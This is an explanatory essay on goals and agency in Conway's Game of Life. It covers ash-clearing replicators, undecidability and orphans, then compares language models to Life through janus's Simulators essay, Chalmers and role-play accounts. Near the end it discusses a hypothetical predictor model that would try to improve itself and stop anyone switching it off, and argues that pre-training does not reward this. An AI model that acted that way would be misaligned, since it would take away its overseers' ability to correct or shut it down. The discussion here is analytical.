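On an empty grid, a universal constructor could be engineered to draw the face. Random cells make this hard because they soon settle into ash that gets in the way. Flint suggests putting an AI in the corner, a pattern that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses about them and acts to produce the face. His AI hypothesis is the conjecture that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than the one it started in does so through perception, cognition and action that are recognizably AI-like. Flint counts a pattern as controlling a region only if it could impose an arbitrary simple shape on it, which rules out things like an exploding star that merely affect a huge region.

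If the hypothesis is true, one could define AI by its influence. This definition requires only a starting region and a later state of the grid, whereas the tests that Orseau and McGregor proposed require a list of the system's inputs and outputs.

Several readers thought a fixed routine might be enough. Ash is statistically much the same everywhere, so a procedure that clears one patch should usually clear the next. Inventing the procedure might take great intelligence, but the designer could do that in advance, so the machine would not have to work anything out.

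Callahan (1994) described a procedure like this for an easier case, a sparse field that contains only blocks. It clears the field one diagonal at a time, starting with the lowest. If no diagonal touches more than k blocks, k groups of three gliders are enough to clear each one, so clearing 1,000 diagonals with k = 5 would take 15,000 gliders. The machine does not need to detect where the blocks are. However, Callahan did not work out the machinery in detail, and real ash contains much more than blocks.

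Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet rearranging a large part of it into a chosen shape seems to require something like an AI. When a reader pointed out that trees and bacteria started small and reshaped the Earth, he said he saw no difference in kind between them and future AIs in this respect. He had almost called his conjecture "the life hypothesis". Treating bacteria as AI-like protects the hypothesis from this counterexample but makes it much weaker. If bacteria qualify, a self-copying machine with a fixed clearing routine probably does too, and we can no longer learn much about thinking from the hypothesis.

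Another reader argued that a proper agent should have to learn the rule, or at least find patterns in its surroundings. In Flint's version, the designer knows the rule and the statistics of the random cells. The reader suggested filling the rest of the grid by a process that favours patterns with short descriptions. The surroundings would then contain regularities that the designer could not foresee but a learner could use, which seems a better test of intelligence than ordinary ash. Defining AI by influence would also exclude a very intelligent system that aimed to change as little as possible.

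### Why Life is hard on machines

An adding machine made of gliders fails if almost any one of its live cells turns off. *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (2025) provides a way to measure this kind of fragility. It changes one cell at a time in settled patterns and treats the results as a Markov process, a series of random changes in which the next pattern depends only on the present one. The rate at which one pattern decays into another is the number of cells whose change has that result. The process stops if the grid empties or the pattern grows too large to follow.

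One can work out these rates for a block by hand.

| Cell that changes | Number of such cells | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| one of the block's own cells | 4 | the block |
| a cell against an edge | 8 | nothing |
| a cell touching only a corner | 4 | a boat (a five-cell still life) |
| a cell level with an edge, with a gap of one cell | 8 | a beehive |
| a cell one place further along from those | 8 | nothing |

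Twenty-eight single-cell changes permanently destroy the block, and sixteen of them leave nothing. Changes further away have no effect on it.

In 2021 an experienced enthusiast wrote that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from every change to a single cell. As of September 2026, LifeWiki's *Problem* page recorded no solution and listed two related problems as open. One, which Conway posed in 1972, is whether a finite pattern can keep its central cell in the same state forever, whatever anyone places outside it. The other is to find an object that can destroy any single glider, from any direction, and then carry on as before.

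Some patterns provide a partial defence against gliders. Eater 2 destroys gliders on four neighbouring paths. A staggered row of another kind of eater can protect one side of a machine, unless two gliders arrive too close together on the same path. The same enthusiast proposed a wall that would collapse the same way wherever a glider hit it, with machinery behind to rebuild it. Repairs would be so slow that a second glider arriving a million steps later might still get through.

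Detecting danger in advance is difficult too. Nothing can cross empty space faster than a glider in the glider's direction of travel, so a warning sent from a detector on its path would at best arrive with it. A machine that detects and destroys gliders, like the one in Dennett's example, would have to destroy them at the detector or already have defences further along the path. Some signals can travel faster, but only through backgrounds built beforehand, such as a field of stripes.

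A machine also can't examine ash without disturbing it. It has to send something into the ash and detect what comes back, and the collision often sets off new activity that throws out more gliders. Life has nothing comparable to light, which lets people see a tree while hardly affecting it.

Life's rule does favour clearing in one respect. Different states can lead to the same next state, so information can disappear, as happens when an eater absorbs a glider. Our physics, as far as anyone knows, preserves information at the smallest scale, so disorder removed from one place has to go somewhere else. No such law rules out an ash-clearing machine in Life. But a pattern can recover from damage only if other states lead back to it. In 2022 Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo proved that some stable patterns have no possible predecessor except themselves, so those patterns can never recover from any damage.

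### Clearing the ash

The forum thread *Life inside the game of life* began when somebody noticed that a glider gun had survived an explosion and its gliders had cut a path through the debris. By early 2015 the same person had run tests that fired gliders into long strips of ash. Firing one glider every 200 or 1,000 steps seemed to clear a narrow path, in some runs for 10,000 cells, but firing one every 30 or 100 steps did not. At one glider every 200 steps, each further cell of path took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. Progress was very uneven, and debris sometimes refilled hundreds of cells of the path. The tests were informal and included no statistical analysis.

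Two kinds of obstacle kept appearing. The first was the crystal, a regular structure that starts from some collisions and grows towards the gun as more gliders hit it. Later debris usually broke crystals up. The second, more serious kind was objects that absorb gliders. Eaters do this, and some common patterns can too, such as the beacon, a period-2 oscillator. The enthusiast had estimated that a path could reach 2.6 million cells before an eater blocked it, but later called this a vast overestimate. Alternating between two neighbouring lines of fire to widen the path looked promising at first but failed in further tests.

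Flint's question revived interest in the problem. One reader slowly fired gliders into ash along twenty adjacent paths, hoping that each collision would on average destroy more than it created, but a "stalagmite" of ash grew back towards the source. Another reader had seen the same thing with glider guns. New methods appeared later that year. After experiments in October 2021, Greene, who had built the first true replicator, wrote that a workable clearing mechanism looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. He thought it might allow a very slow smiley-face machine to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, though he said the technology was not entirely proven.

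The search was still going on in the summer of 2026, when a post in the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* mentioned that an enthusiast called PK22 had been looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash. PK22 had found a pair of spaceships that a single block can absorb and survive, but a clearing machine needs to remove blocks. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a complete machine that clears ordinary ash and copies itself into the cleared space.

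A contributor to *Life inside the game of life* pointed out that such a machine need only fail less than half the time for the number of copies to grow. If each machine tries twice to copy itself before debris destroys it, and each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, it leaves 1.2 copies on average. A line that starts with one machine still has a 44 per cent chance of dying out, but if six lines start independently, the chance that all die out is below 1 per cent.

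To draw the face, each copy could keep track of its position relative to the first machine. It would stop copying itself at the edge of the grid, and at a preset time it would fill its area with still lifes or leave it empty, depending on its position. The machines could put barriers of debris between themselves and their copies to stop explosions from spreading, and neighbouring machines could replace any that were lost. This design needs reliable clearing, which nobody has yet shown, but the machines would not need to learn or plan. If it worked, it would answer the control question and refute the AI hypothesis, except in the weak sense that includes bacteria.

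### Could a rival appear by chance?

The 99 per cent requirement helps only if rival agents are rare in the random region. A simple estimate suggests they are. A particular block of n cells has a 1 in 2^n chance of appearing at a given place, because each cell has a 1 in 2 chance of matching. An area of A cells has about A places, so the expected number of copies is about A/2^n.

A grid 10^30 cells on a side has 10^60 cells. In the discussion of Flint's question, a reader used 10^120 instead and concluded that the random region should contain any pattern that fits into a 20 by 20 square. The correct area gives a smaller square.

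| Size of the block | Number of cells | Expected copies among 10^60 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 | 196 | about 10 |
| 15 by 15 | 225 | about 1 in 54 million |
| 20 by 20 | 400 | about 4 × 10^-61 |
| 64 by 64 | 4,096 | about 10^-1,173 |

The self-copying machines people have built are far larger than any of these. The last row has one cell for each entry in the 0E0P metacell's table of next states, and Anivec's discussion shows that the table is a small part of the design. A grid would need about 2^1,000,000,000 cells before we could expect it to contain a particular machine of a billion cells.

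The estimate doesn't account for the many different blocks that might do the same job. If a million of them work equally well, the expected number is a million times higher, but that offsets only about 20 extra cells in the block. A large machine could have far more variants, because some of its cells may not matter. The estimate also leaves out how small a self-copying pattern in Life can be, which nobody knows.

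The estimate also covers only the first step. Nearby activity would overrun most of these blocks almost at once, so a rival would need protection from its surroundings. One reader suggested a border a million cells thick with blocks scattered through it, which would make the rival even less likely to appear by chance.

However, machines might form later, as in Schroeppel's conjecture about chains of glider collisions. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* reports his argument that such chains eventually create salvos of any length, although salvos of closely spaced gliders are much less likely. But his grid was almost empty, so gliders had room to travel. In Flint's grid, about half the cells start on, so most gliders would soon hit something.

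### What random starts produce

Enthusiasts have been running Life from random starting patterns since the early 1970s. LifeWiki's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search* describes a survey that Nathaniel Johnston ran from 2009 to 2011. Volunteers' computers filled 20 by 20 squares at random, with each cell as likely to be on as off, and ran each square on an otherwise empty grid until it settled. They ran at least 6.4 billion squares and counted about 175 billion objects, or 27 per square. Larger surveys now use the program apgsearch, which sends its results to the public catalogue Catagolue.

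Nobody has reported a self-copying machine from any of these surveys. This isn't surprising, because Johnston's survey could cover only a small share of the possible patterns. By the same estimate, it would have included a particular 6 by 6 block about 21 times, but it had only about a 1 in 450 chance of including a particular 7 by 7 block.

Patterns that grow without limit can be much smaller than replicators. Callahan checked every pattern of up to nine live cells and found that none grows without limit. The smallest that do have ten, and LifeWiki counts 24 of them. Nick Gotts has studied what these patterns imply for nearly empty random grids. If one cell in 1,000 is on, ten particular live cells appear together at about one place in 10^30. A machine with 1,000 live cells would appear at about one place in 10^3,000. The first patterns to spread across such a grid would therefore be simple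 ones that leave debris behind them, long before any replicator appeared.

The blogger mmcirvin (2011) used a similar point to argue that replicators would probably never take over. Organisms on Earth compete for raw materials, but patterns in Life compete only for room. A pattern's area can grow at most in proportion to the square of the time, and some fairly simple patterns already fill empty space at that rate. A complicated replicator could at best grow at the same kind of rate, and would probably be slower. But mmcirvin recognized that the simple patterns usually cannot grow through debris, so a replicator that could would have an advantage.

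### Moving patterns that survive obstacles

Machines can survive more easily in some other cellular automata. Gács (2000) designed one that keeps working even though every cell occasionally makes a random error. Groups of cells act as larger and more reliable cells, groups of those act as still more reliable ones, and so on. But Gács designed the rule to make this possible, so his result does not show that a pattern could do the same under Life's 18-entry rule.

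In Lenia, a cell can have any value between 0 and 1 and changes gradually in response to a wide neighbourhood, so a small disturbance need not switch anything on or off at once. Random starts still rarely produce anything like an agent. In *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability*, Davis and Bongard (2022) found that random starts typically lead to spots and stripes that are not quite static. They then bred starting patterns by selecting those that moved, kept a steady average cell value and did not vanish. This produced moving patterns under all 17 Lenia rules they tried.

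Moving is much easier than surviving a collision. Orbium, Lenia's equivalent of the glider, dies when it runs into an obstacle. Hamon and colleagues, in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), looked for patterns that could survive such collisions. Their search program generated various targets, such as moving a pattern to a particular place, and adjusted both the starting pattern and the rule's numerical settings to reach them. It used gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in the direction that improves the result. This suits Lenia because small changes have gradual effects, but it has no direct equivalent in Life, where each cell and each entry in the rule is either on or off.

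Hamon and colleagues compared 100 patterns from this search with 100 from random search and 100 that people had found by hand. A much higher proportion of those from the new search survived moving obstacles. The team also tested patterns against obstacles that were not used in training, including new shapes, mazes and small, fast-moving "bullets". The patterns from the new search fit the working definition of goal-directedness better than a glider does, because they survive by changing shape and direction in response to what they meet, although this is still far less than controlling a whole grid.

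The success also depended on choosing the rule. Hamon and colleagues could change Lenia's settings until suitable patterns appeared, whereas a designer in Life has to use B3/S23. Even under a rule their search had found, some starting states developed into one or more moving patterns and others collapsed.

### What a rule permits and what usually appears

Building a computer in Life showed that the rule can run a chess program, which Johnston's survey of 6.4 billion random squares could not have shown. But it gave no reason to expect a computer in the next random square. A survey estimates what usually appears from a certain kind of start. Hamon and colleagues' search falls between a construction and a survey, since it shows what appears when somebody is looking for survivors.

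Whether a possible pattern becomes common depends on how it fares once it exists. Gosper, whose group found the first glider gun, reportedly believed that evolving replicators would eventually dominate any large enough random grid. A commenter on mmcirvin's blog, who had discussed it with him, explained that if a replicator that can survive in debris is possible at all, a large enough random grid contains one at the first step. It would be extremely rare at first, but it would spread because nothing else would multiply.

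The commenter doubted that any replicator could be tough enough and proposed a test. A designer chooses any N and builds a core N cells across, surrounded by a protective layer N cells thick. The pattern runs once on an empty grid, for perhaps 1,000N steps, and once for the same time in a random field 100N cells across. The designer wins if the core ends up in the same state both times. The commenter predicted that no design could win because "chaos is too radioactive".

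This task is easier than making Conway's immovable object, because the surroundings are random, not arranged to defeat the machine. It may also be harder than Gosper's argument requires, since that argument allows many copies to die as long as more survive. The ash-clearing experiments bear directly on this disagreement. If they lead to a machine that on average produces more than one working copy in ordinary ash, a vast random grid could eventually look completely different from the ash in every survey so far.

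## What does a rule without goals tell us about the patterns it runs?

Nobody knows yet whether a machine can spread through ordinary ash, and reading the update rule does not answer the question. Yet it is tempting to reason from the rule to its patterns, or from a pattern back to the rule. Life is a good place to test such reasoning because both are in full view. Four arguments of this kind are worth testing:

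- The rule has no goal, so no pattern has one.
- Some pattern has a goal, so the rule has one.
- The rule has no goal, so patterns with goals are rare.
- Some pattern has a goal, so an observer will best predict the whole grid by treating it as an agent.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. One can test an argument by keeping its form and changing its subject. If the new version has true premises and a false conclusion, the form alone cannot support the original conclusion.

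### From the rule to its patterns

Gliders move, and Buckingham and Niemiec's machine adds 14 and 3, although the rule has no entry for motion or addition. Similarly, the rule's lack of a goal doesn't by itself show that no pattern has one.

It is a mistake to infer that patterns have no goals because the rule has none, but the kind of mistake depends on what one takes the rule to describe. If it describes the whole grid, the argument commits the fallacy of division by assuming that the parts lack whatever the whole lacks. But a crowd may have no destination even though everyone in it is going home. If the rule describes single cells, the argument commits the fallacy of composition by assuming that the whole lacks whatever its parts lack. But a glider moves across the grid even though none of its cells move.

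We can sometimes correctly infer a property of the patterns from a property of the rule. For example, each cell responds only to its neighbours, so no pattern can react instantly to something far away. But that inference needs a proof, and so would the claim that the patterns have no goals because the rule has none.

In *Emergence Explained*, Abbott imagines anthropologists who study a tribe whose faces are Life grids. They discover the update rule, which accounts for every light on every face, but a girl called Hacka still puzzles them. She has programmed her face to run a Turing machine. The rule explains how each of her cells switches on or off, but not what the machine computes. Abbott still holds that only the rule ever turns a cell on. One can therefore accept that the rule causes everything that happens and still reject the argument that its patterns have no goals.

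### From a pattern to the rule

The chess player and its reversed version, which tries to lose, both run on the same 18-entry rule table. If a rule had the goals of its patterns, Life's rule would have to aim at both winning and losing the same game. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) describes a hypothetical contest in which two patterns try to turn the same grid into different pictures. The rule applies to both patterns in the same way.

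Saying that the rule has both goals, along with every other goal a program can pursue, would not help anyone predict anything. The argument from a pattern's goals to the rule's goals commits the fallacy of composition if it treats the pattern as a part and the rule as a description of the whole grid.

A pattern is evidence of what the rule permits. Abbott calls this "downward entailment". Once somebody has built a Turing machine in Life, theorems about Turing machines also apply to Life. Likewise, a chess player on the grid would prove that the rule can run chess players.

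One can test where a goal comes from by changing the arrangement of cells and keeping the rule fixed, or by changing the rule and keeping the arrangement fixed. In Life, changing the arrangement is enough to change the goal, but this is not true of every cellular automaton. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, which one of Flint's readers mentioned, describes adjusting the rule itself until the grid grew into a chosen picture and stayed that way, so it is reasonable to look for the target in that rule.

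### Rare patterns and crowded grids

How often a kind of pattern appears depends on the starting grid as well as the rule. Bostrom lists this distinction, between laws of nature and initial conditions, among the ideas people can learn from Life. Somebody could fill a grid with patterns that play chess, or switch its cells on at random, without changing the rule.

Goal-free rules also differ in how readily they produce self-copying patterns. Under B1357/S1357 every pattern produces copies of itself, while no survey of random starts in Life has reported a self-copying machine. Neither rule has a goal, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference. Patterns with goals may well be rare in Life, but the evidence comes from surveys and experiments with ash rather than from proofs. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, write that almost no substantial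 theorems limit Life's long-run behaviour. Even the typical density of live cells after many steps is an educated guess.

Whether a pattern's goal helps to predict the whole grid depends on what else is on the grid. If the chess machine is alone on an empty grid, an observer who can predict its moves can predict nearly everything of interest. On Flint's grid, a machine the size of Rendell's universal machine would cover only about one cell in 6 × 10^51, and knowing that it plays to win would not help the observer predict the rest. An observer could predict the whole grid well from a single goal only if some pattern controlled the whole grid, as in Flint's control question. Flint points out that most patterns, such as a glider gun or a logic gate, don't tend to do this.

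When a grid contains several agents, we need several goals to describe it. In *The "Life" cellular automaton*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1975) imagined computers in Life that know the rule and the entire starting grid, and that must cooperate and compete. Each could simulate the grid, but too slowly to predict its own future. McCarthy concluded that they would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another despite knowing all the physics. Those purposes would belong to the separate computers, so treating the grid as one agent would hide their competition.

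### What the rule does fix

Some limits apply to every pattern because they can be proved for every possible grid. A cell's next state depends only on the three-by-three block around it. Its state after two steps depends only on a five-by-five block, and after t steps on a block 2t + 1 cells on a side. Influence therefore travels at most one cell per step, which is four times the speed of a glider. An agent in one corner of Flint's grid needs about 10^30 steps to affect the opposite corner, whatever its goal.

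Salo and Törmä found a repeating background, which they named köynnös (Finnish for "vine"), where any change to a finite number of cells spreads at this top speed of one column per step, so an agent could not make a small, lasting change to it.

Life is also irreversible. An empty grid and a grid with one live cell both become empty at the next step, and later states don't show which of the two preceded them. No agent in Life could therefore always reconstruct the past. Durand and Róka start from this pair of grids to prove that Life has Gardens of Eden, which are states with no predecessor. Their proof relies on a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill that links such pairs to the existence of Gardens of Eden.

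A counting argument shows why the two go together:

1. Take a five-by-five block whose cells are all off. Switching on its centre cell makes no difference to the next step, whatever surrounds the block.
2. Now take a large square made of k × k such blocks. It has 2^(25k²) possible states, but many of them differ only by these harmless switches. They lead to at most (2^25 − 1)^(k²) different results.
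3. The large square determines the next state of every cell inside its outer ring. Those cells form a square 5k − 2 cells on a side, which has 2^((5k − 2)²) conceivable states.
4. Once k is above about 465 million, there are more conceivable states than results. Some of them therefore have no predecessor.

This guarantees that an orphan, a finite pattern with no predecessor, exists within a square about 2.3 billion cells on a side. The Esolang wiki page *Game of Life* lists a much smaller one from 1971 that fits in 33 by 9 cells.

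Other patterns can exist only early on. Salo and Törmä proved that for every n, some grid can appear n steps after the start but never later. One of their examples can appear at step 28 but no later, so an agent that wanted it at step 29 would fail whatever it did.

Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, found two patterns that can each appear at arbitrarily late steps, although any grid containing both can arise only up to some limited step. One is the other turned through 90 degrees. If the first is on the grid now, it must have been in the same place two steps ago, four steps ago, and so on. A vertical strip of cells through the pattern must also have had fixed values in the past, and this strip gets four cells longer at each end for every four steps back. The second pattern requires a horizontal strip in the same way. If the grid has run for long enough,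 the two strips cross at some earlier step and require different values for the same cell, so the two patterns can't both be present. The longer the grid has run, the further apart they have to be.

Orphans are peculiar patterns, and an agent that only wants to make a rough smiley face doesn't need them. But they show that some aims are impossible for any agent, however clever. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, calls a cellular automaton physically universal if one can make any change to any finite region by arranging the cells outside it. Life is not physically universal, at least if the change must be exact, because no arrangement of the surrounding cells can turn a region into an orphan.

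Planning backwards from a target is also hard. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) presents patterns whose possible predecessors behave like logic circuits. A line of live cells two cells thick acts as a wire. Its predecessor can contain a repeating signal in any of three positions, two of which stand for 0 and 1. Finding a predecessor for the whole pattern means finding inputs that satisfy the circuit, and no known method is fast for every circuit. An agent could avoid this difficulty by planning forwards with parts it understands, as human designers in Life usually do.

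### Why reading the rule is not enough

The same rule can run a pattern that plays chess or leftover debris, known as ash, so an observer also needs to know the starting grid to predict what will happen. Even then, the general problem of whether a finite starting pattern will ever produce a given target is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can determine the answer correctly in every case.

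The proof is a reduction, which means that it uses a supposed solution to one problem to solve another that is known to be unsolvable:

1. Suppose that such a procedure exists.
2. Choose any computer program and build a machine in Life that runs it on an otherwise empty grid.
3. Add a constructor that builds the target pattern if the program halts. Choose a target that the machine will not produce in any other way.
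4. Ask the procedure whether this start ever produces the target. "Yes" means that the program halts, and "no" means that it runs forever.

The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. If a program could always determine whether programs halt, somebody could write a second program that runs the first one on the second's own code. The second program would then run forever if the result was "halts" and halt if the result was "runs forever", so the result would be wrong either way.

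Eppstein notes that no procedure can always tell whether a Life pattern will eventually die out. *More Really is Different* (2008) describes Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can answer a question about the relation between inputs and outputs for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can tell, for every machine that someone might build on the grid, whether it replies to every chess position with a legal move.

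Undecidability rules out a method that works for every starting pattern, but people can still analyse particular ones. It is easy to see what a block or a lone glider will do, and a programmer may be able to prove that a particular chess program always makes legal moves. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) suggests that for some starting patterns there seems to be no alternative to running a simulation. That may be true of a particular tangle of cells, but it doesn't follow from undecidability. For example, an observer who understands Rendell's universal machine can use its table instead of simulating the cells.

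The result also requires unlimited time and space. Anyone can answer a question about a fixed number of steps, such as what a finite pattern will look like after a million, by running the pattern for that long. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out that a finite grid has only finitely many states, so a simulation must eventually stop or repeat itself. This may take many steps, since even a ten-by-ten board has 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The reduction also assumes that nothing disturbs the machine, and Salo and Törmä note that known ways of running unbounded computations in Life need surroundings that don't interfere.

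Undecidability applies as much to machines that search for prime numbers as to goal-directed patterns, so our inability to predict every pattern is no evidence that any pattern has goals.

### What if the chess player has no goal?

A critic can reply that the chess player is a counterexample only if it really wants to win. If it merely behaves as if it wants to, perhaps no pattern in Life has a goal.

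That may be so, but it doesn't follow from the rule. The examples of motion and addition show that the form of the argument is invalid, whatever one thinks of the chess player. The critic could answer that goals differ from motion and addition, and that a lack of goals carries over to patterns as the speed limit does. But the speed limit has a short proof, and nobody has given one for goals. The critic would need an extra premise, such as "nothing that runs entirely on goal-free laws can have a goal".

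This premise makes the argument valid, but it also implies that people have no goals, because the laws of physics have none either, as far as anyone knows. The critic might exempt people because they are conscious, or because they need energy to stay alive. The argument would then depend on that property rather than on the rule's lack of a goal, and the critic would have to show that patterns in Life lack it.

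A pattern in Life behaves the same way whether or not we say it has goals. A strong chess program running in Life would beat an opponent who expected it to play aimlessly because Life's rule has no goals, even if the program never wanted to win.

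## Is a language model to its characters as Life's rule is to a glider?

Someone talking to a language model has to decide what to expect from it, as the chess program's opponent does. In 2022 a writer using the name janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that people often get this wrong because they confuse the model with the characters in its text. The essay, *Simulators*, compares a model that predicts text to the laws of physics, and the characters to things that obey those laws. It also explicitly compares the relation between the model and a piece of its output to the relation between Life's rule and a glider.

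### The simulator and the simulacrum

The essay is about models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next token and released in 2020. A program that samples from such a model extends the text by applying one fixed function repeatedly, just as a program running Life applies one rule repeatedly to update the grid. janus calls the function the simulator and anything that appears in the text a simulacrum. A simulacrum can be a person with plans, but it can also be a storm or a website.

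| In Life | In a language model |
|---|---|
| the update rule | the trained model, with a procedure for drawing tokens |
| the starting grid | the prompt |
| the present grid | the text so far |
| one step | one more token |
| a glider or a chess player | a character or other process in the text |

janus notes two differences. The model's next token is partly random, and the text gives only partial evidence about the scene it describes, whereas a Life grid leaves nothing out.

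The word "simulator" can mislead. On the most defensible reading of the essay, the text is what changes from step to step. The model need not contain a copy of the Earth, or of an author's brain, and run it forward to predict what the author will type.

The essay's main example is an exam in which one student answers a question correctly and another gets it wrong. Both students obey the same physics, so a wrong answer is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about the laws of physics. janus thinks people confuse the two when they try one prompt on GPT-3, get a bad answer and report that the model lacks an ability. The essay cites tests in which changing the prompt made a large difference. Presenting a list-sorting task as Python code raised accuracy by 400 per cent, and changing the order of the worked examples in a prompt raised some benchmark scores by up to 30 per cent.

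The exam example only partly applies to language models, as janus admits. The laws of physics contain no facts about the course, but a trained model stores many facts, so whether a character answers correctly depends on the model as well as the prompt.

One of the essay's readers gave GPT-3 only the chess moves 1.e4 c5 2.d4 cxd4, and it continued the game for both sides. Its next 21 moves were legal, apart from a rook move that didn't specify which rook. Then it moved Black's queen to a square occupied by Black's own bishop. Until that point, one model had supplied the moves of two players who wanted opposite results, just as Life's rule can run both a chess program that tries to win and one that tries to lose.

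### Is the model an agent?

The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point soon after GPT-3 came out. He wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, and compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them. He suggested that people should perhaps assess those agents, rather than the engine, for agency and consciousness. Chalmers did not mention Life, but janus quotes the remark and builds on it.

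On janus's view, whether the model is an agent depends on which level the speaker means. A character who plans a robbery is an agent in the story, at least in the sense of the intentional stance. The model would just as readily continue a story in which the police catch the robber. The model can produce several characters in one scene, and they disappear when the scene ends.

Some people reply that the model is an agent whose one aim is to play its roles accurately, but janus considers this idea as unnecessary as the idea that physics is an agent that cares about obeying its own laws. janus points out that such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, for instance by steering a story towards repetition, and should also try to become a better predictor and stop anyone from switching it off. Pre-training does not reward any of this. The model's predictions are compared with tokens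 that are already in the documents, and its own output never goes back into the text during training, so it cannot make later predictions easier by writing a repetitive story.

This argument shows that pre-training does not reward such aims, but the model could still have them. It also applies only to models trained purely to predict. Post-training scores the model's own responses, so the argument does not cover most chatbots people use today. janus left open the effect of such training.

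### Characters with any aim

The essay's most general claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own power. janus derives this from Nick Bostrom's older orthogonality thesis, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, and from the premise that agents can in principle be predicted.

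The penalty used in pre-training shows why a powerful model might simulate a weak agent. Suppose that in a certain type of chess position, the players in the training data lose their queen through a blunder three times in ten. If a model gives the blunder a probability of 0.3, its average penalty in bits is

−(0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7) ≈ 0.88

If it assumes good play and gives the blunder a probability of only 0.01, its average penalty is

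−(0.3 × log₂ 0.01 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.99) ≈ 2.00

Training therefore pushes the model to predict the blunder as often as it happens, even if the model could find the better move. The same applies to characters' aims. If three in ten characters in a certain kind of story betray their friends, the best prediction gives betrayal a probability of 0.3.

A model's ability also limits which characters it can simulate. A model that cannot work out a grandmaster's moves cannot reliably simulate a grandmaster, whatever the prompt says. But a model's ability could exceed that of the best writer in its training data, because it may combine what it has learned from many writers.

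The thesis is about what a predictor can simulate. Which characters appear depends on the training documents and the prompt, just as the patterns on a Life grid depend on its starting state. The thesis also assumes that training has produced a model that only predicts, as janus notes in a footnote.

### Role-players and conversation threads

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare chatbots with actors instead of cellular automata. They propose that a chatbot plays a character, much as an actor can play a liar without lying to the audience. People can then use ordinary words such as "knows" and "lies" about the character without implying that the model has the human traits that usually go with those words.

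janus had already raised a difficulty with this vocabulary. An actor has a life and aims off stage, so the word "role-play" can suggest that somebody is behind the mask. A glider does not raise the same suspicion, since nobody thinks that Life's rule is pretending to be one.

The role-play account captures something that Life lacks. Shanahan (2024) describes language models as role-playing a distribution of characters at the same time. Suppose a story begins with a stranger trying a door handle, and the text so far fits a burglar and a lost guest equally well. If the next sentence is four times as likely in a story about a burglar as in one about a guest, the probability of a burglar rises from 0.5 to 0.8. On another run from the same opening, the model might produce a different sentence, and the stranger might turn out to be a guest. A grid in Life has only one future, so no pattern on it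 is undecided in this way.

Chalmers has since argued, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that chatbot users are talking to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has the belief. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, though Dennett would have thought that once the interpretation worked, there was little left to settle about whether the belief was real.

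Chalmers also asks which thing the quasi-agent is. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates as the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model, and the conversation thread. One model serves many conversations at once, and different machines may produce successive replies in the same conversation. Chalmers concludes that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread, which includes the conversation's memory. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may take turns running the cart, but the shopper still has one cart with the same items.

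Chalmers doesn't compare threads with Life in the summary of his argument, but a glider also counts as one thing while its cells keep changing. A thread is still different from a simulacrum, since GPT-3's chess game was one thread with two players in it. Chalmers's thread is therefore closer to a region of the grid than to a single pattern.

Congdon objects that Chalmers deals mainly with the mechanics and leaves out what an account of experience would add. That is a fair complaint about a theory of minds, but it matters less for goals, because a pattern can meet the working definition of goal-directedness without being conscious.

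### Can a text predictor run any program?

Life's rule can run any computation, and Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini proved a similar result for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules. Each rule takes two neighbouring symbols in a string and gives one or two new symbols to add at the end. They then wrote a prompt that lists all the rules, gave the model each of the 2,027 pairs, and confirmed that it produced the right output every time.

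The proof needs an unusual set-up in which the model always gives the same output for the same input, and a program adds that output to the end of a string of unlimited length. The model reads the string through a window two symbols wide that moves along one symbol at a time. The simulation is very slow. When the string has ten symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the left takes 20 rounds, and moving it right onto new tape takes 850.

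Schuurmans and colleagues do not discuss Life, but their result supports one part of janus's comparison. A fixed function for continuing text can run any program if it starts from the right text. The result does not support the part about characters, because the same paper proves that a simple table, which picks each symbol based on the previous three, can also run any program with this set-up, and such a table contains no information about people. The ability to run any program is no more a sign of goals in a language model than it is in Life.

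### Gliders in text

Alexandre Variengien, an AI safety researcher, extended janus's comparison in *Gliders in Language Models* (2022). He uses "glider" for any feature of a prompt that the model continues in the text it generates. In his first example, a prompt has a vertical bar after every word, and GPT-3 continues the sentence with the bars in place. After a prompt of about 100 tokens, the bars lasted for more than 1,000 tokens. For a feature to have an even chance of lasting that long, its chance of disappearing at each token must be only about 0.07 per cent. In other runs, GPT-3 started a new paragraph and dropped the bars.

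A glider in this sense can also be a character, such as a politician planning an election campaign. It might even be a pattern no reader would notice, such as Variengien's suggested rule that whenever a sentence contains the word "cat", the next sentence contains a comma.

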